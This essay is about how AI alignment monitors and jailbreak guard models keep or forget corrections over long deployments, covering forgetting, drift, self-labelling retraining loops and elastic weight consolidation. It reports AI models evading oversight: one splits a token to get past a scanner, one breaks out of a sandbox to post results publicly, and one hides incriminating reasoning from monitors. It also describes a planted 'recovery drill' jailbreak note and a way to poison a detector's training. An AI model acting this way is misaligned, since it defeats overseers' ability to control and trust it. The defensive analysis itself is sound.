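# How alignment monitors should retain or forget corrections over long deployments

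## Why some corrections must last and others must expire

An alignment monitor is a classifier that watches another AI system and flags conduct that breaks a policy. Depending on its design, it reads the system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. The monitored system is often an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight that developers now have over the agents they run internally.

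OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes one such monitor. It checks whether an agent has understood its instructions in situations where a mistake would matter, such as moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. It works while the agent acts, so a harmful command may already have run by the time the monitor stops the conversation. A flag means only that someone should look, and OpenAI warns customers to expect missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI uses more layers internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes (small classifiers that read a larger network's internal activity), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

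Both kinds of error lead to corrections, which are labelled examples, rules or weight updates added after the monitor got a case wrong. Reviewers and users both supply them. For example, in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, OpenAI invites anyone whose harmless text has triggered the moderation system to click a thumbs-down icon beside the warning. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses reasoning models to study how users respond, to look for failures that no test anticipated.

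Corrections accumulate over a long deployment, and some should last longer than others. A durable constraint is a correction that should hold for the whole deployment, however rarely it applies. A temporary fix is right only while a particular policy, tool, attack or model version is current. The two can look identical when a reviewer adds them, because each may be a single example with a single label.

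### Four places to put a correction

How easily a team can keep or withdraw a correction depends a good deal on where it is stored. The team can add a labelled example to the monitor's training data, where it has no effect until the next round of training and continues to have one only if later rounds use it again. It can train the monitor on the example immediately, which changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. If the monitor is a language model that works from a written policy, the team can edit the policy. Or it can add an entry to a rule memory, a store outside the network from which the monitor retrieves entries relevant to each case.

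Corrections stored as text are easier to remove than corrections trained into a monitor's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that an operator of an AI assistant can delete a harmful document from a retrieval store, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the parameters, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The same is true of a monitor, where deleting an example from the training data does not undo what the network has already learned from it. A rule stored as text has no effect if the memory fails to retrieve it at the right moment, but people can at least read the stored rules.

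### Four corrections to one monitor

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own servers, with a monitor that reads the agent's commands and reasoning. Reviewers correct the monitor four times in its first few months.

An agent that is short of disk space deletes a folder of old backups, and the monitor allows it. Reviewers then add a ban on deleting backups without a person's approval. This situation comes up perhaps twice a year, so if the monitor loses the correction, there may be no harm for months, until the agent deletes the only copy of something. Keeping the ban forever requires only an occasional approval request. The ban is a clear example of a durable constraint, but its wording can become outdated. If it refers to one folder name, it stops working when the company moves its backups to a cloud service.

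The next example is a jailbreak, which is text written to talk a model out of its rules. An attacker plants a note in a code repository saying that this session is a recovery drill and that all restrictions are off. The agent obeys, and the monitor treats the note as a valid excuse. Reviewers correct the monitor by adding a dozen variants of the note, labelled as attacks, to its training data. If the monitor forgets this correction, the old template works again for anyone who kept a copy. Keeping the correction long after attackers have moved on does little harm unless the monitor has learned to flag the word "drill" instead of recognizing the trick. In that case, the operations team's next real recovery drill sets off false alarms.

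Developers seem to favor keeping such fixes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, describes regression tests, which rerun old failures to check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Those fixes are in the model, not in a monitor, but the same reasoning applies to monitors because an attacker can reuse an old attack with almost no effort.

Suppose a build tool writes long encoded strings into its logs, and the monitor mistakes them for hidden commands, giving reviewers a hundred false alarms a day. The reviewers exempt that log format, which loosens the monitor. If the exemption disappears while the tool is still in use, the false positive rate (the share of acceptable cases that the monitor wrongly flags) jumps, and tired reviewers start to approve things without checking them properly. But if the company later drops the tool and nobody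 removes the exemption, anything in that format still passes unread, even though no legitimate process uses it any more. A persistent agent might well find this gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, after a scanner blocked its attempt to use an authentication token, split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together at runtime.

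The last correction is a rule that the agent must never send source code to an outside service. If the monitor loses this correction while the policy still stands, it doesn't flag code that leaves the company. Eight months later, the company signs a contract with an outside code-review service, and the policy now allows the agent to send code there. The old correction then interferes with approved work every day. It can also return after someone thinks they have removed it. If the old examples are still in the training data, each new round of training teaches the monitor the abandoned rule again, alongside newer examples that contradict it. A policy change from permitted to forbidden would be worse, because the outdated correction would make the monitor miss violations, and users rarely complain about those.

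Frequency of use is a poor guide to which of these corrections to keep. The monitor must keep the backup ban, which applies twice a year, and forget the log exemption, even though it applied a hundred times a day. A scheme that halves an unused entry's weight after a fixed time could drop the ban before anyone needed it.

### Three reasons a correction ages

Drift is a change over time in the cases a monitor sees, or in the right label for the same case. The code-sharing rule became outdated because the right label for the same command changed. The agent's traffic may not reveal such a change, so someone has to tell the monitor. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan offers a way to test a system whose correct answers keep changing. Traffic laws in 2030 may differ from those of 2025, but in either year a self-driving car should respect them in the same way by day and by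 night. Testers can check this consistency without knowing the current law. Similarly, they could check that the coding monitor gives a backup deletion the same verdict whichever command carries it out. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such tests to systems that keep learning.

The cases a correction covers can also stop appearing, because attackers abandon the jailbreak template or the build tool disappears. The label is still correct, but there is nothing left to apply it to. Someone who sees only the traffic can't distinguish this from a lasting constraint that rarely applies. They need outside knowledge, for instance that the company has uninstalled the tool or that the template is still in circulation. Meanwhile, new cases replace the old ones, and researchers have measured how a jailbreak detector falls behind when nobody updates it.

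The monitored system may also change, so a correction that fits one model's habits may not fit its successor. The change can be abrupt, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Earlier models that hit the limits of a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them) would stop and return to the user, but the new one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. Controls that judge one action at a time handle this behavior poorly, because each step can look acceptable even when the full sequence has a result nobody would have approved.

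OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that reads the agent's whole run, and replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original misconduct, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. OpenAI then made further corrections to loosen the system, because the first version was deliberately conservative and interrupted people needlessly.

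Corrections can become outdated even when the new model behaves better than the old one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. A monitor that reviewers had taught to look for telltale phrases in Sol's reasoning would have less evidence to use with Astra.

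### When the monitored model keeps learning

A model that learns while in use has no single date of change, unlike one that is replaced. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as a model's ability to acquire and use knowledge incrementally throughout its lifecycle, typically by changing its parameters.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and they usually have a legitimate purpose. CodeBot learns from these exchanges, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it. This would change the traffic reaching a monitor deployed beside CodeBot. Requests that CodeBot once refused on its own would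 now end in running code, and the monitor's corrections would date from when such cases were rare.

A forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes the problem as the loss of a last-mover advantage. Developers now apply their safety measures to a model that does not change afterward, whereas a model that learns in deployment keeps changing after those measures are applied. For a monitor that developers trust, the post recommends fixed weights and minimal access to the agent's memories, since changes to either could make the monitor less trustworthy. The agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, because that would train it to get past the monitor. One remedy in the post is to skip the learning update whenever the monitor rejects an output.

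A monitor whose weights never change cannot forget anything, but it also cannot learn a correction through training, so every correction has to go into the written policy or the rule memory. This makes corrections easier to withdraw, but their effect depends on how well the monitor applies the text.

Both pieces reason about hypothetical systems and do not report experiments on monitors. According to the Oxford piece, from January 2026, continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models, and in June Goemans and colleagues still described the current generation as largely static. For now, a correction is more likely to become outdated because of a new model version than because of continual learning.

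### Why new lessons erase old ones

Goemans and colleagues give catastrophic forgetting as their reason for keeping models static. This is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains further on new data. It happens because the same weights serve many behaviours. Training on a new example changes the weights to reduce the error on that example, and ordinary training does not check how the change affects a rule learned six months ago. Training the coding monitor on two hundred harmless log files may therefore weaken the backup ban, even though the logs have nothing to do with backups.

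Stability is a network's ability to retain what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. A perfectly stable monitor would keep enforcing the code-sharing rule after the company reversed it, while a perfectly plastic one would follow the latest batch of complaints and forget the backup ban.

Researchers use three main families of methods to reduce forgetting. Rehearsal, also called replay, mixes stored old examples into each new round of training. Regularization penalizes changes to what earlier behaviour depends on. Parameter isolation gives different lessons separate weights, or separate directions in weight space, so that new lessons do not overwrite old ones. All three protect an old lesson whether or not it is still right, so someone has to decide which lessons to protect.

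Chan thinks forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and developers can replay old data or train small sets of added weights. But Chan also calls current solutions incomplete, since most work for a single step and do not accumulate. A monitor that is corrected for years needs solutions that accumulate.

Chan considers it still an open question how to know what to hold constant and what to update. The slides borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience easily revises the beliefs at the edge but hardly changes those at the centre. The Oxford piece proposes an engineering counterpart, with stable components for safety behaviour and adaptable ones for everything learned in use. The four corrections are easy to sort this way in hindsight, but the code-sharing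 rule would have looked like core policy on the day the reviewer added it.

### What the evidence covers

Most of the published tests use guard models or chat models with safety training, not a monitor like the one in the example. Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The tests simulate the passage of time by giving the model several datasets one after another, so the experimenter knows the right label at every point and can measure exactly what the model has forgotten. But a guard model typically judges a message or a short exchange, while an agent monitor may have to judge days of work, and a sequence of datasets only crudely approximates a company changing its mind.

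There is less evidence from real deployments. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had run a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one agent's run). Longer accounts may exist, but five months is too short to show whether a monitor retains a constraint that applies twice a year. The article adds that OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how many real cases its monitor missed. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether a monitor that flags nothing has forgotten a constraint or had no violations to catch. By July OpenAI had built a new monitoring system for its long-running model, so a company that planned to study one monitor for years might replace it before the study ended.

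## A jailbreak detector retrained every week on its own labels

Few teams have published what happened to one classifier over many months of use. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) approximated such a record after the fact, using dated prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the earliest prompts, then ran it on the later ones a week at a time, as if it were in service. The detector is a guard model that reads a single prompt and decides whether it is a jailbreak before the chatbot answers.

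### Ten months of dated prompts

The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates, each with a blank for a harmful request, and voted on how well they worked. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 usable templates. The copies don't show how often people used each template, so the researchers estimated this from the votes. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, half the time favouring templates with the most votes, since a newcomer will probably pick a famous one, and half the time favouring those whose votes were rising fastest, since experienced users follow trends. They filled in a different harmful request each time a template was used, to keep the detector from memorizing the requests.

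The other 900 jailbreaks come from an existing collection of prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. The researchers relabelled it, mostly by hand, because its labels were poor. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These also needed cleaning, because a manual check of 1,200 suspicious prompts found 54 jailbreaks.

So three quarters of the attacks follow a model of how people choose jailbreaks rather than a log of what they sent. Each template appears about forty times on average, so a detector that learned a template in March will probably be tested on it again in June. The detector may well do worse on real traffic.

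Even so, a detector that nobody updated got worse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on the first month of data with human labels. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector became a little less confident about new jailbreaks each month, and this gradual decline mattered a great deal for the remedy.

### The weekly loop

The remedy starts from the same detector, trained on the same month of human labels, and uses no human labels after that. At the end of each week, the current detector labels all of that week's prompts. The researchers treat these labels as correct, add the labelled prompts to all the earlier data, and train a new detector on the whole collection. The new detector then handles and labels the following week's prompts.

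A detector retrained on its own labels can learn to recognize new jailbreaks that resemble those it already detects. A new jailbreak often shares much of its wording with older ones, so the detector labels it correctly, but with less confidence. Training on that example makes the detector more confident about similar prompts, which helps it recognize the next variation. The method works as long as each week's attacks are close enough to the previous week's, because a detector can't learn from its own labels to recognize a completely unfamiliar attack.

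In this dataset, the detector's own labels were good enough to retrain on. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks, while the one retrained weekly on its own labels caught 99.7%, reducing misses from about 42 per thousand jailbreaks to 3. Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector each week with the true label for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice. It also caught 99.7%, so human labels added no measurable benefit. In the last month of data, a detector retrained only once a month did as well as the one retrained weekly.

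One reason for caution is the high share of jailbreaks in this dataset, roughly one prompt in six. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the 19,650 harmless prompts produce about 20 false alarms, compared with almost 3,900 correct detections, so nearly every prompt the detector labels as a jailbreak is one. On a service where one prompt in ten thousand is an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks, and the same false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the loop adopted its labels at that threshold, most of the new jailbreak examples used to train the next detector would be harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues point out that harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in practice, but their experiments keep the one-in-six mix.

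### Where self-labelling fails

Piet and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the loop fails. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each version caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Version of the detector | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one month of starting labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Full model, one week of starting labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
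| Full model, retrained only on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not reported |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama), all weights trained | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Classification head on a frozen model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The human-label column hardly moves. Every version could learn the task when its labels were right, which suggests that bad labels caused the failures.

When the detector started with only one week of human labels, self-training did slightly worse than no retraining, and the detector could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate. I would not conclude much from the half-point gap alone.

 

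Each of these variants ran only once, and even in the main experiment, which the researchers repeated ten times, the detector without retraining had a margin of error of two points. At a stricter 0.3% false positive rate, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels still helped, catching 97.3% of jailbreaks against 95.5% without retraining. The effect of retraining less often is more convincing. When the detector started from one week of labels, at the same false positive rate, detection fell from 97.3% with weekly updates to 95.6% with monthly ones and 95.5% with updates every two months, the same as with no retraining. With human labels, detection never fell below 99.6%. A detector that starts with few labels makes more labelling mistakes, and longer gaps between updates give the traffic more time to drift from its training data.

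To save money, Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was most uncertain about, expecting it to learn the most from those prompts. This cut detection from 99.8% to 97.8%, and using only the most uncertain tenth cut it to 96.8%. The detector is also most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least sure about, and leaving out the easy cases makes those mistakes a larger share of the training data. They report no run with a random half, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

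The frozen model is especially relevant to monitors because it resembles a probe, with a small classifier on top of a network whose weights never change. It did better than any other version when retrained on human labels, but got worse on its own labels, falling from 96.4% to 95.6%. This is a single run, but it suggests that trying to keep a probe current without reviewers could make it worse.

The detector did worst on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on two kinds of jailbreak that software generates by automated search and that don't appear in the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer from the chatbot, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. In the weekly loop, the prompts it missed would enter the training data as harmless examples, and the next detector would learn to let them through.

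A second check, which examines what a prompt does instead of how it reads, caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It takes prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the request, and tests whether the same jailbreak also works with other kinds of harmful request. On the ordinary dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It acts too late to block the first answer, but it gives analysts new examples with better labels than the detector's own. A team could also decide when to stop trusting the retraining loop by using an alarm for attacks that match no known source, such as the one Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*.

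All of this assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did could send prompts every week that it only just accepts, and the detector would then be retrained on them as harmless examples.

### What it costs to keep everything

The weekly loop is the most complete form of rehearsal, because every round of training includes every old example. If the detector stopped recognizing February's jailbreaks, those errors would raise its loss in December's training, so no one has to decide which corrections to protect.

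The drawback of keeping all the data is that the training set keeps growing. If *n* prompts arrive each week, the round in week *t* trains on *tn* of them, and the total over *T* weeks is *nT*(*T* + 1)/2. A deployment that lasts twice as long therefore needs about four times as much training. Piet and colleagues had only about 540 prompts a week, which a modern data centre can easily handle, but they warn that the approach may become too expensive over several years. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) adds that a team that retrains the whole model has to verify all its earlier decisions again. Replaying a small sample of old data requires less training, but the sample may leave out something that matters.

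An example can also stay in the training data and lose its influence. Suppose the coding monitor learned its ban on deleting backups from a dozen examples. They make up a smaller share of the training data every week, and the monitor can get all twelve wrong with almost no effect on its average error. Testing with jailbreak templates that recur dozens of times doesn't show whether this happens to rare examples.

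### The same idea on 2026 traffic

Tests that follow real dates are still rare. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) includes a "temporal" condition, but it inserts public jailbreaks into a stream at a chosen point, regardless of when people wrote them. The closest successor to the weekly experiment is a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the Chinese company Sangfor updated six times between April and June 2026, each time because customers' traffic had revealed a threat that it missed. Three of the threats were new styles of jailbreak, and three were kinds of harmful content new to the model.

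Sangfor's loop doesn't rely on the model's own labels. People first confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Other language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless variations, and an automated check removes those with the wrong label. The system keeps 50 to 70% of each batch to slow the dataset's growth, then trains a new model from the original base on all the data it has kept. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the loop harder to poison.

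The guard model still detected earlier threats after later updates. Performance was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed threats and false alarms. On the first new threat, the model scored 96.7 just after learning it and 96.2 five updates later. On the second, it rose from 21.6 before any update to 99.0, and ended at 99.1. Its scores on six public safety benchmarks stayed level or improved. Six updates in about two months is a short history, but these were real threats in the order they appeared.

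Ming and colleagues also found that training only on hard examples, meaning new ones that the old model got wrong or was uncertain about, lowered performance by 8 to 9 points in the two cases they tested. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation here, because the system had checked them. The old model let most gambling requests through and blocked nearly all role-play, including the harmless kind, so a training set made of its mistakes was unbalanced. The easy examples restored the balance.

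Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a lighter approach in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their guard model updates a small set of added weights, and only when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It kept an F1 of about 85 on its original data while learning new attacks. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, it never adapted to two of the three new kinds of harmful content, because those requests looked like ordinary traffic and did not trigger an update.

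A detector with a low false positive rate in testing may have a higher one in deployment, whichever loop a team uses. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied jailbreak detectors that read a chat model's internal activity. They used a tidy set of written instructions to set the alarm threshold, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but on one chat model it also cut average detection from 96.5% to 57.0%. Piet and colleagues used real users' prompts, which helps, but another company's users may write differently.

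Thresholds also become less reliable over time. In a malware test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gave 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months, while the usual measure of overall accuracy barely changed. Monthly retraining kept the false-alarm rate below 0.2% in every month but one.

Corrections can interfere with each other even when the underlying model stays fixed. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compares each prompt with a stored set of known attacks. They replaced some of these with examples of an attack family the detector had been missing. On one chat model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another chat model, average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the target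 family also fell. A team that tested only the target family would have missed most of this damage.

### When the right label changes

Piet and colleagues assume that the prompts and the proportion of attacks among them may change over time, but that the right label for any given prompt does not. In their notation, *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) can change while *p*(*y* | *x*) cannot. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, since a prompt that is an attack in February is still an attack in December. However, it means that no correct label in the dataset ever becomes wrong, so the experiment can test whether a detector keeps up with new cases but not whether it can discard an outdated correction.

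For example, a new contract made the coding monitor's code-sharing rule outdated after eight months. A monitor that trains on its own labels would get no information about the contract, so it would keep labeling the approved uploads as violations and add more of those labels to its training data each week.

Human labels would teach the detector about the change, but slowly, because a classifier trained on two different labels for the same kind of case tends to predict the more common one. If uploads arrive at a steady rate, the new label would need another eight months to become as common as the old one.

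The team could delete the old examples and retrain from the base model. Unlike a model whose weights are updated repeatedly, one trained from the base without the old rule has nothing to unlearn. But deleting the reviewers' original correction isn't enough if the monitor has since labelled hundreds of uploads according to that rule. Those labels pass the rule on to the next model, and they are hard to find unless the team has recorded where each label came from.

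Sangfor's six updates don't fill this gap, because each one added a threat and none withdrew a rule. Its system would probably make a rule hard to withdraw. A new version goes live only if its score on every earlier threat falls by no more than five points. If Sangfor decided to allow something it used to block but left the old test in place, the system would treat the change as a fault and train the model further on the accumulated data, including the old labels.

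## Guard models that stopped working after harmless fine-tuning

Piet's team and Sangfor both avoided forgetting by training a base model afresh on all the data they had kept. Continuing to train the guard model already in service on only the new data takes less computation. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage this can do when the new data are harmless. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to simulate a company adapting a guard model to its own field, such as medicine or law. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards.

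The training was light. It took three passes through the data, or about 190 weight updates, and changed only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of low-rank weights added to the frozen network.

### What the 20 prompts measured

Hossain and colleagues used keywords to classify each reply as a refusal, harmful help or neither. They also recorded the activity in each network's last layer and measured the distance between the average activity for harmful prompts and for harmless ones. A score called CKA, from 0 to 1, measures how much the network still treats the same prompts as similar to one another.

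| Guard model | Refused | Neither refused nor helped | Distance, harmful to harmless | CKA after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 15% → 100% | 12.2 → 0.0 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 65% → 90% | 11.0 → 7.9 | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% → 15% | 90% → 75% | 12.3 → 10.0 | 0.83 |

LlamaGuard is the exception. Its internal separation of harmful and harmless prompts shrank by about a fifth, yet it refused slightly more often than before. Before fine-tuning, it neither refused nor helped on 18 of the 20 prompts, which is a good reason to distrust the behavioural scores. A guard model is meant to output a label, such as "unsafe" followed by a category, and a keyword search for refusals would probably count that as neither. Many of those 18 replies may therefore have been correct. The extra refusals may only mean that fine-tuning on Alpaca made LlamaGuard respond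 like a chatbot.

The same doubt applies to the other two models, since Hossain and colleagues don't report how often any of the three models labelled prompts correctly. The sample is also small, so each prompt accounts for five percentage points. Granite Guardian's fall is far too large to be chance, WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is borderline, and LlamaGuard's change of two prompts means very little.

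In a larger test on four public collections of harmful requests, WildGuard's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, with LlamaGuard used to classify the replies. This is stronger evidence that the model changed, but the test still measures WildGuard's performance as a chatbot rather than as a guard model.

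Granite Guardian's internal measurements are also strange, because the distance, the CKA score and the similarity between old and new activity all came out at 0.00. This would be expected if the last layer's output had shrunk to almost nothing for every prompt. A numerical fault during low-precision training could cause this just as well as a loss of safety knowledge could, and Hossain and colleagues report no repeat run that would help distinguish them.

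The paper suggests that guard models are more fragile than chat models because they concentrate the difference between harmful and harmless content into a few internal directions. But only one of the three guard models collapsed. WildGuard's separation between harmful and harmless content improved slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, on a measure that accounts for the spread within each group, while its refusals fell.

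Alpaca also differs from a batch of monitor corrections because it teaches a new task with a different kind of output, whereas corrections only change the verdict on some cases. Ordinary corrections would probably do less damage per example. Still, a guard model that writes neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is dangerous if the surrounding software blocks a command only when the output is "unsafe".

### A spring on every weight

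The best-known form of regularization, which penalizes damaging changes during training, is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. Training minimizes this sum:

Total(θ) = New(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here θ is all the network's weights, and New(θ) is the error on the new data. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and aᵢ is its value when the earlier training ended. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to the earlier behaviour, λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and Σᵢ sums the terms for all the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

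The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, a team runs the old examples through the trained network and measures how steeply the log-probability of the right label changes with that weight. The estimate is the average of the squared slopes, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* sets out. A weight with no effect on the old verdicts gets an importance of zero, so the penalty does not hold it near its old value.

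The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Training on the old data makes some settings of the weights more probable than others, and those probabilities become the starting point for learning from the new data. They are too complicated to store exactly, so EWC replaces them with a bell curve for each weight, centred on its old value and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. This approximation ignores how weights work together and is accurate only close to the old values.

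Suppose a monitor had two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both at 1 after earlier training. The ban on deleting backups depends heavily on the first weight, so F₁ = 9, while F₂ = 0.25. Reviewers add a batch of harmless log files. The error on the batch is ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 3)², which starts at 4 and would fall to 0 if both weights moved to 3. In the table, λ = 1 and the estimated added error on old cases is the sum of ½Fᵢ(θᵢ − 1)² over the two weights.

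| Training method | First weight | Second weight | Error left on new batch | Error added on old cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Equal springs of average stiffness | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

EWC beats the equal springs on both counts, because it lets the second weight do most of the learning.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They trained it on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Ordinary training on a second task ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally largely preserved the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC managed both. In sequences of ten Atari games, agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game, while agents with it learned several.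 Unlike in monitoring, the right answers to an old task never change in these experiments.

### Holding outputs or internal activity in place

A team can also let the weights change freely and penalize changes in the network's outputs. Li and Hoiem (2016) do this for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting*, without needing any old data. Before training, they run the new images through the old network and record its outputs for the old tasks. They then train on the new labels, with a second error term that grows as the network's outputs for the old tasks move away from the recorded ones.

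The recorded answers are probabilities. The method takes their square roots and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives small probabilities more weight. For example, 99% safe and 1% unsafe becomes roughly 91% and 9%. The new network therefore has to reproduce the small probability the old one gave to the less likely answer, as well as its verdict.

Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may be a poor sample of the old task. This would be a serious problem for a monitor. The old monitor's verdicts on two hundred log files contain little information about backups, so holding those verdicts steady does little to protect the backup ban. Li and Hoiem's old and new tasks also have separate output layers, while a monitor usually has one. If the old monitor gave a log file a 90% chance of being an attack and a reviewer has relabelled it harmless, the two error terms push the same output in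 opposite directions. A team would have to switch off the second term for every case a reviewer had corrected.

Hossain and colleagues instead penalize changes in the network's internal activity. They begin with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeats, and record how the original guard model represents each one at several layers. They then extract 32 directions per layer, giving extra weight to the direction between the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, they run the prompts through both the original model and the new one, and the penalty grows with the square of any shift in the representations along those directions.

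The method has "Fisher" in its name, but it calculates each direction's importance from the squared activity along that direction, not from squared gradients. It therefore strongly protects directions with a lot of activity, whether or not the verdict depends on them.

The strength of the penalty, λ, changes during training. Every 20 steps, the method compares the directions in which the new task and the penalty would move the weights. λ rises if they conflict and falls if they agree. After smoothing, the rule amounts to multiplying λ by 1 − 0.025*s*, where *s* runs from −1 for complete conflict to +1 for complete agreement. Training for 190 updates allows nine adjustments, so even with complete conflict every time, λ could rise only from 0.1 to about 0.125. If a step means a small batch of eight examples rather than an update, λ could reach 0.25.

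With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 0% without it and 85% originally. WildGuard refused 20% and LlamaGuard 25%. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning, although it rose from 0% to 10% for requests involving physical harm. Hossain and colleagues attribute this increase to limited coverage of physical harm in their prompts.

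Granite Guardian's recovery from 0 refusals to 15 is too large to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues promise ablations, which are runs that remove one component at a time, but report none in either the preprint or the published version. They also don't compare their method with EWC or with equal penalties on all directions. They don't report how well the penalized models learned the Alpaca task either, which matters because a penalty strong enough to prevent all learning would also preserve the refusals.

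Some of the internal measurements also conflict. In the main results, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in Granite Guardian recovers to 93% of its original value. In a plot in the published version, the distance falls from 20.39 to 0.04 after fine-tuning and recovers to only 2.80 with the penalty, or 14% of the original. The plot may show the same data projected into fewer dimensions, but Hossain and colleagues don't explain the difference.

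### Forgotten or only hidden

If Granite Guardian's collapse was real, the model may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but no longer output labels that reflect the difference. The second problem is much easier to repair.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Then they trained it on ten harmful requests with refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%. Safety training usually involves more than 100,000 examples, so ten could hardly have retaught all of it. Most of what the model had learned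 must still have been there. The paper calls this spurious forgetting.

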